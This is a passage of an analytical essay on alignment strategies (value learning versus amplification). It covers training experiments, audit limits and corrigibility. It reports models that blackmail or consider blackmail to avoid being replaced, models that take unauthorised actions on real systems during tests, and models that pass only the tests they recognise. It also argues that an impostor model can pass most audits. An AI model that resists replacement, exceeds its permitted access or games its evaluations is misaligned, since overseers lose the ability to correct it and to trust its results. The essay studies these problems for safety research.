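A different set of examples did equally well with one twenty-eighth of the data. In these, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, so the model never has to act or resist temptation itself. The model trained on them also behaved better than the others on a broader audit of its conduct. A model that had only learned to recognise the blackmail test would have gained little from advising other people. This result is encouraging for value learning, and it fits Kosoy's argument that a learner needs few labels when it already has most of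 the concepts.

The direct method, training on near-copies of the tests, improved the scores without improving the results of the broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some training of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the blackmail scores would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

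Training on documents and stories helped too. Kutasov and colleagues used invented documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and fiction about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. The researchers don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks reward cheating.

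Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, came closer to testing what Wentworth had proposed. They trained two copies of a small language model on different documents. The first copy's documents attributed a taste for certain cheeses to valuing affordable things, and the second's attributed it to valuing American things. They then trained both copies on the same examples, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

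So a few narrow examples can lead a model to a broad value it has already encountered, much as Wentworth hoped. But the examples fit two values, and which one the model adopted depended on the text it had been given beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann had already shown that the same behaviour fits many sets of goals.

The method also worked on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues wrote a guide to how an AI should think about its own replacement, and trained two larger models first on documents about the guide and then on simple conversations that followed it. Harmful behaviour in tests like the one with Kyle fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, however, the second model did about as well without the documents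 as with them, and both rates were too close to zero for the test to show a difference.

Explaining the reasons behind rules did more than adding detail to stop models from reinterpreting the rules to justify harm. One model that had learned only a short list of rules did this in 20% of cases. More detailed rules cut the figure to 12%, and explanations cut it to 2%. Explanations may make rules harder to misread by making their purpose clear.

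Narrow training can also cause harm far outside its subject. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic let you decode and direct an LLM's* mentions that a model that learns to write insecure code can become misaligned in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. *A Case for Model Persona Research* adds that models have sometimes "turned evil" after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, or after learning to cheat for reward. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes models' character traits as highly fluid and their source as poorly understood. If a small amount of good advice can improve a model's conduct everywhere, a small amount of bad code can presumably worsen it just as widely, and the developers may not know which of their million training environments contains that code.

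The most recent assessment gives less reason for hope than the experiments of May 2026. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and had no systematic evidence about larger ones.

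Events outside the laboratory support Lindsey. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on every production model since Opus 4.5. Those methods had nearly eliminated blackmail in the tests, but they evidently didn't give the models values that they would keep to when a task strongly encouraged them to act otherwise.

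### Whether anyone could tell

Wentworth said plainly that if his route worked, people wouldn't be able to tell for sure. A system with good values and a system that wants to appear good will both pass most tests. Suppose that a developer thinks the two equally likely before testing. The good system passes an audit 99% of the time and the impostor 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the system is good is

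$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.51.$$

The audit has raised the developer's confidence in the system from 50% to 51%. If an impostor passed only 20% of the time, a pass would raise that confidence to 83%. A test is therefore worth running only if a bad system would be likely to fail it, and a bad system is least likely to fail a test it has trained on or can recognise.

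Nobody can safely test an AI in the situations that matter most. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls these "dangerous inputs", meaning cases where an AI that went rogue would have a real chance of succeeding. Developers can check that a model follows instructions when it has no such chance, but they have to infer that it will still follow them when it has one. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't yet rule out situations where Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

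Looking inside the model could settle the question if researchers knew what to look for. Wentworth hoped they might find the part of a network that represents human values, but that now seems further off than it did in 2020. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Anthropic's team has made a similar change in favour of work that can help within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says that better tools have become more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already help with monitoring at Anthropic, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

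Amplification offers more opportunities than value learning to check whether it works. Developers can compare X's answers with the group's, and the group's answers with an expert's. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, or research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended. If non-experts reach the experts' verdict with the model's help, that is evidence that the method works on questions the non-experts couldn't answer alone. Value learning has no comparable test, because nobody is an expert on what people would want after long reflection.

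The evidence still extends only as far as the best available experts can check. People would have to assume that a method that helped a novice match an expert would also help an expert judge a superhuman plan. They could at least measure whether the method's accuracy fell as the gap between the judge's ability and the task's difficulty widened, and a steady decline would be a reason to stop.

### Correcting a mistake afterwards

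In amplification, people decide what counts as a good answer throughout training. Once Hugh learns about the hatchery fish, he can tell his copies to ask which salmon were wild, and the next version of X will learn to ask as well. The developers may have to go back several rounds, because every model since the first bad count has learned from it. They may also need a new X if the old one has learned to resist inspection. But they don't need to know what X values in order to repair it, as long as they have kept an earlier model they trust.

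A system that acts on its own model of human values is harder to correct. If the model is slightly wrong, the system will treat an attempt to change it as a threat to what people really want. Assistance games reduce this problem only while the system is uncertain about those values. Once it has learned all it can from its users' objections, it has no reason to defer to them. If researchers could find the representation of values inside a model, they might repair it directly. Wentworth wanted a way to copy such a representation into new systems, which would also let a developer who found an error keep it out of later systems.

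Developers now try to make accepting correction one of an AI's values. When Kutasov and colleagues generated examples of good behaviour, they got the best results by instructing the AI to argue openly against rules it found unjust while "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision". After training on the advice examples, a model in Kyle's company considered five options, including blackmailing him and spreading gossip about him, and decided to accept being wiped because the company's leaders had properly authorised it.

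This combines learned values with Christiano's idea of corrigibility. It could fail if the two conflict, as they would for Collman's Hugh, who disobeys when he thinks the stakes are high enough. The model in the test stood to lose only its own existence. If a model believed its replacement would harm millions of people, the same values that led it to reject blackmail might lead it to resist being replaced.

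### Whose values result

Somebody has to choose Hugh for HCH. The choice is at least visible, and people can object to it, but Hugh's judgement then shapes every answer. A tree of many different people would be more representative, but it would lose some of the trust between copies that HCH's supporters count on, and somebody would still have to decide whose verdict counts at the top.

Value learning seems more democratic because the data can come from everyone, but someone still has to decide whose labels to collect and how to settle disagreements. Wentworth himself noted that values vary a good deal between cultures, and an average of conflicting values may be one that nobody holds. Kosoy's fishing community also raises the question of whether to learn from what people do together or from what they say they want.

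In practice, a company writes the values down, as Anthropic does in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and conduct it intends for its models. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on that character, but warns that the models' behaviour may not always match it. The cheese experiment suggests that two developers could train on identical examples of good behaviour and get models with different politics because they had written different explanations.

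Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* says that a document can't anticipate every value that comes up in millions of daily conversations about things like whether to take a new job or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. The company instead hopes the model will apply good judgement in context. The values users encounter therefore come partly from Anthropic and partly from what the model has made of the human writing it learned from.

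The result need not be bad. Hubinger, posting as evhub, compared trusting what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection with trusting what a median human would want. He called it "a pretty close call" and said he would probably pick Claude, depending on the details. This is one researcher's impression of a model made by his own employer, and he remained very worried about later models. But it suggests that the standard Wentworth set for HCH, a person with a bureaucracy, isn't obviously higher than what developers already get by other means.

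It is also unclear how firmly a model holds the values it can describe. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A model might know its developer's values very well and still treat them as facts about a character.

### Whether developers still have to choose

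Current training uses parts of both approaches. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. This resembles Wentworth's route, in which a model learns a concept from unlabelled data and a few labels then identify it. But in current training the labels identify a character, which can be helpful and honest without embodying what humanity as a whole wants, so the target is closer to the narrower ones that Byrnes preferred.

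Other steps look more like amplification. To make their advice examples, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft an answer, reread the whole conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to fit. This slow process produced a better answer than the first draft, and they then trained a model to give the better answer straight away. When they left out the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

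No human plays the part of H in this loop. People supply a written standard at the start and copies of the model apply it, so the method needs little human labour. It works as long as the model already understands the standard about as well as the people who wrote it. If the model misreads a passage of the constitution, it will repeat the mistake in the draft, the review and the rewritten answer, and no person is there to catch it.

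Developers can therefore combine the methods, and probably should. They can use human writing to give a model the relevant concepts, explanations to select among those concepts, and groups of people and models to check the result. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which developers train on easier tasks because it is efficient and use scalable oversight to verify that the skill has carried over to harder ones.

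Developers must still choose between the two approaches when they disagree. Suppose a future model recommends a plan for the river, and a group of people with AI helpers can find no good reason for it. The model may have learned people's values more accurately than the group understands them, or it may have learned a different goal. A developer who trusts learned values would let the model go ahead, while one who trusts amplification would stop it until the group could follow the argument. The second policy gives up plans that are good for reasons people can't be brought to understand. But with current tools, nobody can tell a wiser model from a misaligned one here, and it is easier to approve a good plan late than to undo a bad one.

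The first policy could fall short even if the model had an excellent character. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the assistant's character accounts for everything a model does, or whether other sources of agency exist outside it. If other sources exist, training the character would not be enough, and someone would still have to check the plan.
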